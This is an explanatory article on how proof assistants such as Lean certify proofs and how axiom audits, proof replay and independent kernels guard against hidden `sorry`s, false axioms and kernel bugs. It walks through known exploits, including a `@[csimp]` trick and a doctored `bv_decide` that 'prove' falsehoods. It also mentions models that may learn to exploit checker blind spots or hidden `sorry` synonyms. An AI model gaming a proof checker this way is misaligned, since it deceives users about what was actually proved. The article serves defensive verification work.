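# Auditing axioms and re-checking machine-generated proofs with independent kernels

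## What are you trusting when software says a proof is correct?

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. People write and check these proofs in programs called proof assistants, the best known of which are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to prove theorems, and engineers use them to prove claims about software, for example that a sorting routine always returns its input in sorted order. Language models now write formal proofs too. These are often longer than anyone wants to read, and people usually believe them because the proof assistant accepted them.

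Software can report that a proof is correct even when the theorem has not been fully proved. The theorem may rest on a claim that nobody proved, the checker may have accepted the output of compiled code without checking it, or the checker itself may have a bug. One defence is an axiom audit, which lists every axiom (a statement accepted without proof) and every admitted result (a claim left unproved but treated as proved) on which a theorem depends. The other is re-checking, which runs the stored proof through a checker again, either the same one or one that other people wrote separately. How much either defence helps depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for "checked" to mean "proved".

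### One theorem, from text to stored file

In his slides on Lean, Leonardo de Moura, who started the project, proves that the square of an odd number is odd. He defines `odd n` to mean that n = 2k + 1 for some number k, so the theorem is `odd n → odd (n * n)`, where the arrow means "implies". The only idea in the proof is which number plays the role of k for n². If n = 2k + 1, then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so that number is 2k² + 2k. De Moura's proof is four short commands, called tactics, each of which runs a program. One extracts k from the hypothesis, another supplies 2k² + 2k, and the last finishes the arithmetic.

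According to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of Lean's reference manual, Lean first parses the text into a syntax tree and expands any abbreviations. The elaborator, a large part of the system, then turns the tree into complete terms of a much simpler core language. It fills in what the text leaves out, such as that n is a natural number and which multiplication the star stands for. It also runs the tactics, which are metaprograms, meaning code that runs while Lean checks the file. Together, the tactics produce a proof term, the complete low-level proof object.

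For this theorem the proof term is a function. It takes a proof that n is odd, which is a pair consisting of a number k and a proof that n = 2k + 1. It returns another pair, consisting of the number 2k² + 2k and a proof that n · n equals twice that number plus one. In Lean a statement is a type, in roughly the programmer's sense, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a value has the right type.

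The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, does this check and decides whether to accept each definition and proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's handbook for people who want to write their own kernel, describes the steps. The kernel confirms that the environment, the record of all declarations accepted so far, has no declaration of the same name, and that the statement is a proper type with no loose variables. Then it works out the type of the proof term for itself and compares the result with the statement. The two need not match letter for letter, because the kernel can unfold definitions and compute. For example, it can treat `odd (n * n)` and "there is a k with n · n = 2k + 1" as the same statement. If the comparison succeeds, the kernel adds the theorem to the environment.

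De Moura also shows a wrong proof that 3 is odd, which gives 2 as the number k. That would require 3 = 5, so Lean rejects it. The tactic that is supposed to prove the equation would fail before the kernel checked the proof. The kernel matters when a bug in the tactic lets it produce a term anyway.

After Lean processes the whole file, it writes the additions to the environment into a compiled `.olean` file. The `.olean` file stores the terms as they were laid out in memory, so another file that imports the theorem can load them quickly, without proving or checking anything again.

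Most of this machinery needs no trust as far as the proof is concerned. Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated because they only produce a term, and the kernel rejects a bad one. The translation of the statement does need trust, because the elaborator also decides what `odd (n * n)` means in the core language, and the kernel accepts a correct proof even if the statement is the wrong one. According to the manual chapter, every ordinary route into the environment passes through the kernel, but Lean is an open system, and a badly written metaprogram could bypass the kernel to add something unchecked. ammkrn restricts the claim that tactics need no trust to proofs that are exported and checked elsewhere. For a proof that never leaves Lean, the user also trusts the parser, the elaborator and the rest of the system in which the kernel runs.

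### The de Bruijn criterion

The idea of trusting only a small checker goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who conceived Automath in 1968. In *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022) call it the first theorem prover that actually worked. De Bruijn's group tested it on a whole textbook, Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, with little computing power and, according to TU Eindhoven's *About Automath*, almost no software support. Automath's ideas influenced the calculus of constructions, the logic on which Coq was built. Lean's kernel implements a version of the same logic.

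*On Kernel Size*, a set of personal notes by pqnelson, traces the name "de Bruijn criterion" to a 1997 article by the logician Henk Barendregt. Barendregt asked why anyone should believe a theorem announced by a complicated computer system whose software may contain errors. His answer, which he credited to de Bruijn, was that proof objects should be public and written in a formalism that a reasonably simple program can verify, and that a person should be able to check this program by hand. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, notes that the proof may run to several megabytes while the program that verifies it stays small, and a sceptic can even write their own checker.

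This works because finding a proof and checking one are different problems. Barendregt and Wiedijk point out that no procedure can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, but a program can always decide whether a given object is a proof of a given statement. The search can therefore use any method, including a student's guesses, an unreliable heuristic or a language model, without adding it to the trusted base. In *Lean*, their notes to an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say that Lean suits AI-assisted mathematics because it separates a small trusted kernel from untrusted proof terms.

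Lean's designers push work out of the kernel to keep it small. The core language has no pattern matching or free-form recursion, so the elaborator must rewrite recursive functions in terms of a few primitive operations before the kernel checks them. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Mario Carneiro, a logician who has written a second kernel for Lean in Lean itself, writes in *Lean4Lean* (2024) that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel over the entire release history of Lean 3. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel, largely for speed, with fast arithmetic on big numbers and some richer data types, and these extensions introduced soundness bugs.

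Trusting a kernel also means trusting the logic it implements. Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory, together with some standard assumptions about very large infinite sets, is consistent. That proof does not directly cover two features that came with Lean 4. The logic is probably the least worrying part of the trusted base, since the known bugs are programming errors, but re-checking proofs with other kernels for the same logic cannot remove the need to trust it.

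Not every proof assistant keeps its proofs. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, compares the de Bruijn criterion with a rival design from the 1970s in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022). By his account, proof objects filled up the memory of Robin Milner's early system, Stanford LCF, so Milner had its successor carry out each proof step and then discard it. The programming language guaranteed that a value of type "theorem" could be obtained only by applying the rules of the logic. Isabelle descends from this design. It has a kernel in the full sense, but a sceptic has to trust that kernel, because the design produces no certificate that an independent program could check. Paulson does not think this a great loss, and he would rather have proofs that people can read. However, few people will read a long machine-generated proof, and for such a proof a stored proof object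 is worth more than he allows.

### Dafny and Verus: an answer without a proof

Much machine-written verified software is checked without a proof assistant, using auto-active verifiers such as Dafny, a programming language with verification built in, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The programmer writes ordinary code and annotates it with what each function may assume about its inputs, what it must guarantee about its result, and what stays true on each pass through a loop. The tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, usually Z3, which is an automatic prover for formulas about things like numbers and arrays.

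The solver searches for a case where all the assumptions hold but the guarantee fails. If it reports that no such case exists, the tool marks the function as verified. If it finds one or runs out of time, the tool reports an error.

Dafny and Verus translate a program into formulas and pass them to a solver, which spares the programmer most of the proof. That is why people like these tools and why models do well with them. The drawback is a larger trusted base. In Lean, a search produces a proof term and a small program checks it. Dafny and Verus normally accept the solver's answer and store no proof term that anyone could check afterwards. You therefore have to trust both the solver, which is a large and heavily optimised program, and the code that translates the program into formulas. A bug in either can cause a false claim to be verified. An axiom audit still makes sense, because a Dafny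 or Verus program can contain an `assume`, which tells the solver to take a claim for granted. Re-checking is much harder because there is no proof object to re-check.

### Three ways in which "accepted" can mislead

A checked proof most commonly misleads by relying on an unproved assumption. Lean's `sorry` placeholder stands in for a missing proof, and the elaborator turns it into an axiom. If a lemma deep in a library contains `sorry`, every theorem that uses the lemma still passes, and the editor still shows the blue double check mark beside it. The kernel correctly verifies that the theorem follows from the environment, but the environment includes the unproved axiom. An axiom audit can reveal such assumptions, using Lean's `#print axioms` command or the corresponding listings for Dafny and Verus.

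Checking can also fail when the kernel is correct. Lean checks proofs in parallel and loads stored results from other files, and a bug in that bookkeeping code could admit an unchecked declaration. A metaprogram could also admit one deliberately, because it runs in the same process as the kernel and can access its memory. To address both problems, a tool such as lean4checker reads the stored declarations and runs them through the kernel again in a fresh state, where the original metaprograms are no longer running. An axiom audit alone is weak protection because it inspects an environment that the metaprogram may already have altered.

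The kernel may also have a soundness bug, in which case replay through the same kernel repeats the error. The remedy is an independent kernel, a checker for the same logic written by someone else. In slides from June, Lean (2026) lists the official C++ kernel, the Rust checkers nanoda and nanobruijn, and Carneiro's lean4lean, and invites anyone to submit more. The reasoning is that two programs by different people seldom share a mistake, so a disagreement between them points to a bug in one.

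Two faults that became known within a week of each other in July 2026 show why it is useful to distinguish these cases. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug let a malicious metaprogram get any statement accepted, but only if it ran inside the kernel's own process, and the developers note that such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. Checking the proof in a separate process was enough to prevent the attack.

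Lean (2026) fixed a worse bug on 28 July, in version 4.32.2. Ramana Kumar had found that the kernel skipped part of its type check for certain data types that nest inside others. An exploit could be stored with the proof, so it could fool even comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for suspect proofs, when comparator relied on the official kernel. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, although Kumar showed that one proof term could combine the kernel bug with an unrelated nanoda bug that had already been fixed.

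### Honest and malicious proofs

How many of these remedies a proof needs depends on where it came from. In the manual's chapter on validating proofs, Lean's developers call a proof attempt honest when its goal is a valid proof. It may contain mistakes or use buggy tactics, but it contains no code written only to get around the system. Malicious code goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The developers put un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious category.

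Treating a model as a possible attacker when it was only asked to prove a lemma is a precaution, and implies nothing about the model's motives. A system that developers have trained, or set to search, for output that the checker accepts may find a loophole as readily as a proof, and no one can tell which it is until someone has read the file. The de Bruijn criterion makes an untrusted proof term safe to check, but a model usually hands over a Lean source file, and building that file runs whatever code is in it. The Lean manual warns that a determined attacker's file can compromise the user's system during the build, after which no further check can be trusted.

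The manual then gives four checks, each stricter than the one before. For everyday work, it is enough to look for the blue double check mark, which shows that the kernel accepted the theorem given its imports. The second check is `#print axioms`, which should report no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The third replays the stored proofs with lean4checker. The fourth uses comparator, which builds the suspect file in a sandbox and exports the proof. It then checks outside the sandbox that the proof establishes exactly the trusted statement, which is the theorem as written by the person who wants it proved. The user can also enable independent kernels for this step. The developers reserve this last check for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI.

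## How does Lean list the axioms behind a theorem?

To audit a Lean theorem, you write `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name, anywhere after the theorem. Lean prints a line such as `'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]`, or a line stating that the theorem depends on none. The command works from the terms stored in the environment, not the text of the source file.

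### The algorithm

Every declaration in the environment has a name and a type. Definitions and theorems also have a body, which for a theorem is the proof term. Types and bodies refer to other declarations by name, so the environment forms a graph, and an axiom audit is a search through this graph.

Lean's documentation for the underlying function, `collectAxioms`, shows that it keeps a set of the names it has visited and a list of the axioms it has found. Both start empty. Beginning with the name that the user typed, the function does the following:

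1. If the name is already in the visited set, skip it. Otherwise, add it to the set.
2. Look up the declaration with that name in the current environment.
3. If the declaration is an axiom, add its name to the list.
4. Go through the declaration's type, and its body if it has one, and repeat these steps for every name that occurs there.

When no names remain, the command prints the list. The visited set keeps the search manageable, because a theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, can reach the same basic lemma by many routes.

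Step 4 applies to axioms too, because an axiom's statement can mention something that depends on another axiom. An earlier version of the code did not account for this. According to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference, the bug, now fixed, could cause the list to omit the axiom that flags trust in the compiler when a proof relied on running compiled code.

Here are four declarations, one of which has no proof:

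```
def square (n : Nat) : Nat := n * n

theorem le_square (n : Nat) : n ≤ square n := sorry

theorem le_square_succ (n : Nat) : n ≤ square n + 1 :=
  Nat.le_succ_of_le (le_square n)

theorem seven_le : 7 ≤ square 7 + 1 := le_square_succ 7
```

All three theorems are true, but nobody has proved `le_square`. The table works through `#print axioms seven_le` by hand. It leaves out the names for numbers, `≤`, `+` and the like, which lead to no axioms.

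| Name visited | New names in its type or body | Axioms found so far |
|---|---|---|
| `seven_le` | `square`, `le_square_succ` | none |
| `square` | none | none |
| `le_square_succ` | `Nat.le_succ_of_le`, `le_square` | none |
| `Nat.le_succ_of_le` | none | none |
| `le_square` | `sorryAx` | none |
| `sorryAx` | none | `sorryAx` |

The command prints `'seven_le' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]`, although the word `sorry` appears neither in `seven_le` nor in the lemma it uses. Lean warns about `sorry` when it processes `le_square`, but not when it processes the theorems that depend on it. If `le_square` is in a library that was built earlier, the warning no longer appears.

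Sometimes the warning does not appear. Wieser (2025), in *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, gave an example with two theorems that each hid a `sorry` in an automatically generated helper lemma. With parallel processing switched off, only the first theorem produced a warning, presumably because Lean reused its helper lemma for the second. An audit should still detect that the second theorem depends on `sorry`, because it follows the reference to the helper lemma wherever the lemma came from.

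The list contains `sorryAx` once, no matter how many gaps exist, and does not show where they are. To find them, someone has to search the dependency graph again and record which declarations mention `sorryAx` directly. Lean users have written scripts for this, but the scripts run slowly on theorems deep inside Mathlib.

The list also describes one particular proof. For example, the Lean manual defines `nextOdd`, a function that returns the next odd number together with a proof that the answer is right. The proof is school arithmetic, but the tactic that produced it brought in all three standard axioms. A different proof might avoid them.

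### What the three standard axioms say

The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter describes `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` as important to how people do mathematics in Lean. Most mathematicians rely on all three without thinking about it.

`propext`, short for propositional extensionality, is the axiom that two propositions are equal if they imply each other. For example, "P or False" and "P" imply each other, so a proof can replace either one with the other wherever it occurs.

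`Quot.sound` is an axiom about quotients, the types you get by treating certain elements of a type as the same. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 1 and 13 are the same hour. Given a relation `r`, `Quot.mk r a` is the element of the quotient that corresponds to `a`. The axiom states that if `r` relates `a` to `b`, then `Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b`. Lean's library uses it to prove that two functions are equal when they give equal outputs on every input.

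`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element, without giving a method for finding it. Together with the other two axioms, it implies the law of excluded middle, which states that every proposition is either true or false.

These axioms are safe to use together if Lean's logic with them is consistent, meaning it cannot prove `False`. Carneiro's consistency proof translates Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each term becomes an element of its type's set. A false proposition becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a fixed set with one element. This makes `propext` true, because two propositions that imply each other become the same set. A quotient becomes a set of equivalence classes, which makes `Quot.sound` true, and set theory's axiom of choice justifies `Classical.choice`. A Lean proof of `False` would translate into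 an element of the empty set, so set theory would be contradictory too.

The set theory has to be somewhat stronger than ZFC, the usual axioms. Lean has an infinite sequence of universes of types, each an element of the next. To translate a universe, Carneiro needs a set so large that forming function types, pairs and so on from its elements never leads outside it. Inaccessible cardinals are the sizes of such sets, and ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that any exist. Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after adding, for every natural number n, the claim that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Set theorists generally consider the consistency of this extended theory a mild assumption. The result covers only the three standard axioms.

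Whether these axioms are harmless also depends on the project. *Checking which axioms are used in a project* (Brasca, 2025) describes a formalisation of synthetic differential geometry, a theory of smooth functions that is incompatible with classical logic. The project deliberately contained one custom axiom, and Brasca needed to be sure that no proof used `Classical.choice`, which almost any other project would accept but which would have broken his.

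### Reading any other name in the list

`sorryAx` takes any type and returns an element of it. Since Lean represents a statement as a type and a proof as an element of that type, `sorryAx` proves every statement, true or false. A theorem that depends on it has not been proved. The name also appears when a proof fails partway and Lean fills the gap to continue with the file.

Names containing `_native`, or `Lean.trustCompiler` in versions before 4.29, mark steps that Lean settled by running compiled code.

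Any other name is a custom axiom, and the theorem holds only if that axiom does. The name may not reflect what the axiom says, since a false axiom can be called `helper_lemma`, but the `#check` command prints the full statement. Marking an axiom as private does not keep it out of the list. Nawrocki (2019), in *Axioms don't respect private*, asked whether this was a bug in Lean 3, and another user replied that it was the right behaviour, because otherwise people could slip in extra axioms unnoticed.

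Custom axioms have legitimate uses. For example, some problems in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers, come with their own axioms. A proof may use those axioms but not add others.

It can be hard to tell whether a custom axiom is safe, and Lean has no way to check this. The manual gives an example that many programmers would accept. It concerns functions that turn one list into another and work for every type of element, such as reversing a list or dropping its first item. The axiom states that applying such a function before or after changing each element gives the same result. This holds in some programming languages, but Lean's classical logic allows a function that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and leaves every other list alone. Suppose a list has one element, which is not a natural number, and you change that element to 42.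 If you change the element first, the function returns the empty list. If you apply the function first, you end up with a list containing 42. The axiom makes these two lists equal, which is a contradiction from which Lean can prove anything.

### Automating the check

People forget to run commands, so projects build the check into their files. Lean's `#guard_msgs` command compares the message another command prints with a message that the author wrote down beforehand, and raises an error if they differ:

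```
/-- info: 'seven_le' does not depend on any axioms -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms seven_le
```

With `le_square` unproved, this raises an error. According to the manual, the check is meant to stop a library update from silently adding an axiom to a theorem that used to be clean. By default, the comparison is exact apart from spacing, so it also raises an error if a proof stops using one of the listed axioms.

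This method covers only the theorems listed. Brasca wanted to check every declaration in his project. The alternative was to check the last one by hand and hope that it used all the others. Commelin (2023), in *forbid_axioms*, had asked for a command at the top of a file that would raise an error whenever a declaration depended on a forbidden axiom. Brasca adapted a linter (a program that scans code for problems) by Damiano Testa to report only the declarations that depended on `Classical.choice`.

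For proofs from an untrusted source, accepting only the axioms on an allow-list, usually the three standard ones, is safer than rejecting a list of forbidden axioms, because the forbidden list goes out of date. For example, a script that rejected `Lean.trustCompiler` stopped catching compiled computations in Lean 4.29, when they began to appear under other names. The independent checker nanoda takes an allow-list through its `permitted_axioms` setting. AXLE, a proof-checking service, also rejects unexpected axioms, and has separate options to admit the axioms generated by one particular tactic and axioms that belong to the statement.

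### Why searching for forbidden words works badly

Searching the file for `sorry` and `axiom` can miss axioms that a theorem depends on. The search would pass `seven_le` if `le_square` were in another file. Searching the imported files as well could still miss synonyms for `sorry`, such as the tactic `admit`. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, has remarked that AI developers occasionally post about being surprised by these synonyms, presumably after a model found them in training. A metaprogram can also add an axiom while Lean checks the file, without the word `axiom` appearing next to the theorem.

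A word search also rejects good proofs. It flags a comment such as "no sorry left in this file", a lemma called `sorry_free`, and an abandoned draft that the final theorem never uses. An audit ignores all of these because its search through the graph never reaches them.

Word searches are still useful for catching problems that don't show up as axioms. The developer of SafeVerify, a tool for judging submitted Lean proofs, also wanted to check that submitted programs could run. He found no robust way to test this in Lean, so he resorted to banning certain keywords, which he called a hack.

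### Can the list be wrong?

The command looks only at which names occur in a proof and doesn't check whether the proof is valid. If a metaprogram bypasses the kernel and records "2 = 5" as a theorem, with a meaningless, axiom-free term as its proof, the command reports that the theorem depends on no axioms. A metaprogram can also change how the command behaves.

Bugs alone have caused the audit to give wrong answers. In version 4.19, Lean began processing proofs in parallel and kept a separate environment for declarations that had gone through the kernel. The audit then silently skipped any declaration missing from that environment, so it could miss the axioms behind a lemma that had failed to check. Thomas Zhu, a Lean user, explained that the failed lemma would normally produce its own error, but he worried that a future exploit might suppress that error.

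*A better Lean checker* (Rute, May 2025) proposes an official tool that would check stored proofs, track their axioms and compare each theorem with a reference statement. Rute asked that the tool not rely on `#print axioms` or `collectAxioms`, because they are user-interface code that may have bugs. He knew of two past cases where `#print axioms` had given a misleading result, although lean4checker would have rejected both proofs. He also wanted the Lean developers to treat any failure of the new tool as seriously as a kernel bug. He was concerned that models trained by trial and error might learn to exploit any blind spot in the check.

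Carneiro disagreed with part of this. He thought it was a bad idea to discourage people from using `collectAxioms`, which as far as he knew was correct for any environment that the kernel would have built. He thought the danger came from malformed environments, and that the remedy was to replay the stored declarations through the kernel before listing the axioms. SafeVerify already did this, but Carneiro found that it trusted the files a submission imported. An attacker who controlled one of those files could put a fake theorem there, and it would go unchecked.

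Zhu suggested that if the command lists axioms A₁ to Aₙ for a theorem C, there should be a proof, using no axioms, that A₁ to Aₙ together imply C. A tool could construct that proof and pass it to the kernel, so that nobody would have to trust the search. He also suggested a simpler remedy, in which the checker refuses every axiom outside the standard three. Any theorem that such a checker accepts can rest only on permitted axioms, because no others enter its environment. Nanoda's `permitted_axioms` setting works on this principle.

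Carneiro seems right about the search itself, which is short and simple. Rute's worry still applies to anyone who runs `#print axioms` inside an untrusted file and does no further checks.

Lean's newer module system has caused the opposite error, a false alarm. A file that imports a module gets a theorem's statement without its proof, so the theorem looks like an axiom inside Lean. In a February discussion started by Mayorov (2026), *theorem vs axiom elaborating difference*, Robin Arnez explained that `#print axioms` therefore gave an error in modules, since it would otherwise have listed every imported theorem as an axiom. AXLE had a similar bug and for a time wrongly rejected valid proofs that used modules.

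### Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light

Rocq's equivalent is `Print Assumptions`, which also searches the dependency graph. It lists an admitted lemma by name with its statement, so a gap like the one in `le_square` is easier to locate than in Lean. It also reports definitions for which the user switched off a kernel check, such as the check that a recursive function terminates. Rocq's logic has no built-in counterpart to Lean's three standard axioms, so excluded middle appears in the list whenever a proof uses it. The command does not report when a proof relied on Rocq's fast evaluators, including the one that runs compiled code. Hidden proofs have caused false alarms in Rocq too. Coq's *Print Assumptions spuriously reports axioms from module types defined in another file* describes one such bug, which the developers fixed in 2018.

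Isabelle records which oracles each theorem depends on, though it does not normally store full proofs. An oracle is a program whose answers Isabelle accepts as theorems without a proof. The command `thm_oracles` lists all the oracles behind a theorem, including those used by earlier theorems. Isabelle's version of `sorry` counts as an oracle, so the command catches unfinished proofs. The listing omits ordinary axioms, so it won't reveal a false axiom that a user has declared and used to derive a theorem. The user has to look for the axiom separately.

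HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small kernel written in OCaml, keeps one list of axioms for the whole session. Calling `axioms()` returns every axiom introduced so far. A fresh session has three: one about functions, one about choice and one stating that an infinite set exists. HOL Light's function for creating a theorem without proof adds an entry to the same list, so unproved claims appear there too. The list does not show which theorems depend on which axioms. If it contains only the original three, no theorem in the session depends on any others. If it contains an extra entry, any later theorem might depend on it, so all of them are in doubt, including those that never used it.

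## Why are proofs that run compiled code a special case?

An axiom with `_native` in its name records the result of a computation. Lean compiled a program, ran it and accepted the answer "true" without the kernel checking the steps. People accept this because some theorems need much more calculation than the kernel can do.

### Why anyone would skip the kernel

Suppose you want to prove that every even number from 4 to 10,000 is the sum of two primes. You can write a program that tries every case, and prove once that if the program returns true, the statement holds. Lean's `decide` tactic builds proofs this way, and the kernel itself evaluates the program to confirm that it returns true.

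The kernel is slow at this because it unfolds definitions and simplifies terms instead of running machine code. Its shortcuts cover little beyond arithmetic on Lean's built-in natural numbers. In Voss's discussion thread *Trusting native_decide* (2025), Carneiro remarked that a user's own copy of the natural numbers, with the same definition, would be extremely slow because the kernel would count in unary.

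The `native_decide` tactic uses the same argument but compiles the program and runs it. Henrik Böving, who works on Lean's automation, says this is several orders of magnitude faster.

The `bv_decide` tactic also relies on compiled code. It proves facts about bit-vectors, which are numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, such as the 32-bit integers in a processor. For example, x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 · (x AND y) holds for all 32-bit x and y, but the 2⁶⁴ pairs are too many to try. Lean (2024) introduced the tactic in version 4.12 and gave AWS's LNSym project, which verifies cryptographic routines written in ARM assembly, as an example.

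`bv_decide` looks for a counterexample. It turns the arithmetic into a circuit on single bits, then turns the circuit into a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several bits to have a certain value. An outside program called a SAT solver searches for bit values that satisfy every clause. If none exist, the solver writes a certificate, a list of steps that ends in a contradiction.

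*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) gives a small example with three bits. Two of its clauses are "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Since x₃ is either true or false, they imply "x₁ or x₂". With a third clause, "x₁ or not x₂", this gives x₁. The other three clauses give "not x₁" in the same way, so no choice of bits satisfies all six. Each step is easy to check, and Lean's library contains a checker along with a proof that any formula the checker reports as unsatisfiable is unsatisfiable. Nobody has to trust the SAT solver, because the checker rejects wrong certificates.

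These proofs are hard to check in the kernel because of their size. Carneiro suspected that the kernel could handle small certificates. Böving replied that the tactic also has to show that the clauses match the original problem, which it does by rebuilding the circuit. He added that almost every real problem he had seen led to a circuit with hundreds to millions of nodes. Problems simple enough to solve in preprocessing don't need compiled code.

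Some certificates in mathematics are much larger. Szeider's tool imported 174 terabytes of them into Lean for the empty-hexagon problem, a question about sets of points in the plane. Mathlib has a command that turns a certificate into an ordinary proof term, but the term grows with the certificate, and the command ran out of memory in Szeider's tests.

### What enters the trusted base

A proof by native evaluation is sound only if the compiled program gives the same answer as its definition in Lean's logic. That depends on an unverified compiler, which translates definitions into machine code, and an unverified runtime, which manages memory and supplies basic operations on things like strings and large numbers.

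It also depends on replacements. Authors can tell the compiler to use different code in place of a definition, in three main ways:

- `@[extern]` links the definition to a function written outside Lean, usually in C. Lean requires no proof that the two agree.
- `@[implemented_by]` substitutes another Lean function, again without a proof.
- `@[csimp]` substitutes another Lean function, and requires a theorem that the two are equal.

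Lean could hardly run programs without replacing some definitions with faster code. For example, the logic defines addition by repeatedly adding one, but compiled programs call a fast arithmetic library instead. Meiburg (2025), *idea*, proposed a version of `native_decide` that rejects replaced code, but Wieser pointed out that it could not add natural numbers.

Anyone can add a replacement in any file, including the one that contains the proof. Carneiro objects that someone who accepts `native_decide` trusts the compiler plus an unlimited set of extensions to it. He also said that some of the replacements in Lean's own core disagree with the logic. One example is input and output. The logic treats the state of the outside world as a value that each operation receives and passes on, so a program could keep an old state and return to it later. The compiled program ignores that value and continues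 from the current state.

### The old design: one label for everything

Until version 4.28, `native_decide` first defined a Boolean, say `c`, whose value was the answer to the question. It then wrote a lemma that used `Lean.ofReduceBool` to conclude that `c` is true, and passed the lemma to the kernel. Kyle Miller, who works on Lean, described these steps in Rothgang's thread *Linter for native_decide* (2025).

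The axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` states that if `Lean.reduceBool c` equals some value, then `c` equals that value too. In the logic, `Lean.reduceBool` returns its argument unchanged, but the official kernel had a special rule for evaluating it. The kernel ran the compiled code for `c` and used the result.

The second name, `Lean.trustCompiler`, was an axiom used as a marker. It asserted only that `True` is true, but `Lean.reduceBool` referred to it, so an audit would list it for any proof that used the function. According to Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, Lean's developers added it because proofs had been able to use native evaluation without any axiom showing up. In the same thread, Robin Arnez showed that `Lean.ofReduceBool` could be proved from the kernel's special rule, so the trust was in the rule, and the axioms served to make it visible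 in an audit.

Other checkers did not have the rule. Tools such as lean4checker and comparator have no access to the Lean compiler, so they could not check these proofs. The nanoda checker could accept `Lean.trustCompiler` by itself, because that axiom states only that True is true, which is harmless. Nanoda's daily run on Mathlib had to permit the axiom because two definitions in the core library mention it. The run would still have caught a `native_decide` proof, because such a proof also depends on `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

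### Why the label said too little

In March 2025, *Axioms used by csimp are not reported* (Wieser, 2025) showed how to prove that 1 = 2 with an axiom that the audit missed. Wieser declared a false axiom and used it to prove that two definitions, one equal to 1 and the other to 2, were the same. He marked this theorem with `@[csimp]`, so the compiler swapped one definition for the other, and `native_decide` used the compiled code to complete the proof. The axiom list for the final theorem contained only `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

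The audit failed because it follows names in proof terms, and the proof term mentioned only the original definition, not the false theorem the compiler had used. Carneiro had run into the same problem when considering support for native evaluation in lean4lean. The compiler keeps no record of the `@[csimp]` theorems it applied, so a separate program can't reconstruct which axioms they relied on. He suggested recording the theorems during compilation.

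Kim Morrison, who works on Lean and Mathlib, proposed banning nonstandard axioms in such theorems. Wieser preferred a warning, so that people could still leave a `sorry` in one while they worked. Morrison wanted the warning to ignore `sorry`, but Wieser objected that a user could then hide an unfinished proof behind the compiler and believe the project was complete.

Two months later, Carneiro (2025) discussed `bv_decide` in *ofReduceBool and all that*. Böving had defended the tactic by saying that it runs only code from Lean's core library, whose replacements people can review. Carneiro replied that someone who receives a finished proof cannot easily tell whether `bv_decide` produced it, because every native computation has the same label.

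He illustrated this with a file that secretly changed what `bv_decide` does. The changed tactic relied on a Boolean whose definition was false but whose compiled code returned true, and the instruction that caused the mismatch no longer applied by the end of the file. The file "proved" `False`, apparently by an ordinary call to `bv_decide`. The axiom list looked like that of a legitimate proof and the definitions looked normal when he printed them, so the only trace was in the compiled code.

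Carneiro first suggested giving `bv_decide` its own version of the axiom. Böving replied that anyone else could use that version too, and Carneiro conceded that it would help people keep track of honest uses but would not stop an attacker.

### One axiom per computation

Lean 4.29 replaced the shared label. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced the change in February with the axiom list of a test theorem before and after:

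```
before: propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool,
        Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound
after:  propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
        bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5
```

The tactic itself now compiles and runs the Boolean expression. If the result is true, it adds an axiom stating that this expression equals true, and the kernel treats this like any other axiom. The axiom's name includes the names of the theorem and the tactic, and in an editor the user can click on it to jump to where the tactic ran. Lean's manual describes the old machinery as deprecated and due for removal.

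Under the new design, a theorem's axiom list distinguishes `bv_decide` steps from `native_decide` steps and shows how many computations the theorem used. Each axiom is also a specific claim that someone can inspect. In Carneiro's example, the axiom would state that a Boolean equals true although its definition makes it false. Anyone could see the contradiction by unfolding the definition, at least when the computation is small enough to do by hand or in the kernel.

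External checkers can now check the rest of the proof. Nanoda treats a native axiom like any other axiom, so it can verify that the theorem follows from it if the user has permitted the axiom by name. Nanoda still does not run the computation, so if a permitted axiom is false, nanoda can accept a false theorem even if nanoda has no bugs.

After the change, proofs still depend on the compiler, the runtime and every replacement being correct. The new axiom does not list the replacements behind it, so Wieser's hidden axiom would stay hidden. The axiom's name does not prove where it came from either, because a metaprogram can add an axiom with any name and statement, and could imitate `bv_decide` without running anything. To be sure, you have to read the axiom's statement and run the computation again in a clean copy of Lean.

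Large projects produce many of these axioms. Szeider's biggest imports depend on hundreds of thousands of them, and he argues that this is no worse than depending on one, because they all rely on the same compiler and runtime. He could have shortened the list by grouping the computations, but considered that a cosmetic change. His argument works because every axiom comes from the same checker, which he has proved correct in Lean. It would not cover axioms that each came from a different program written by a model.

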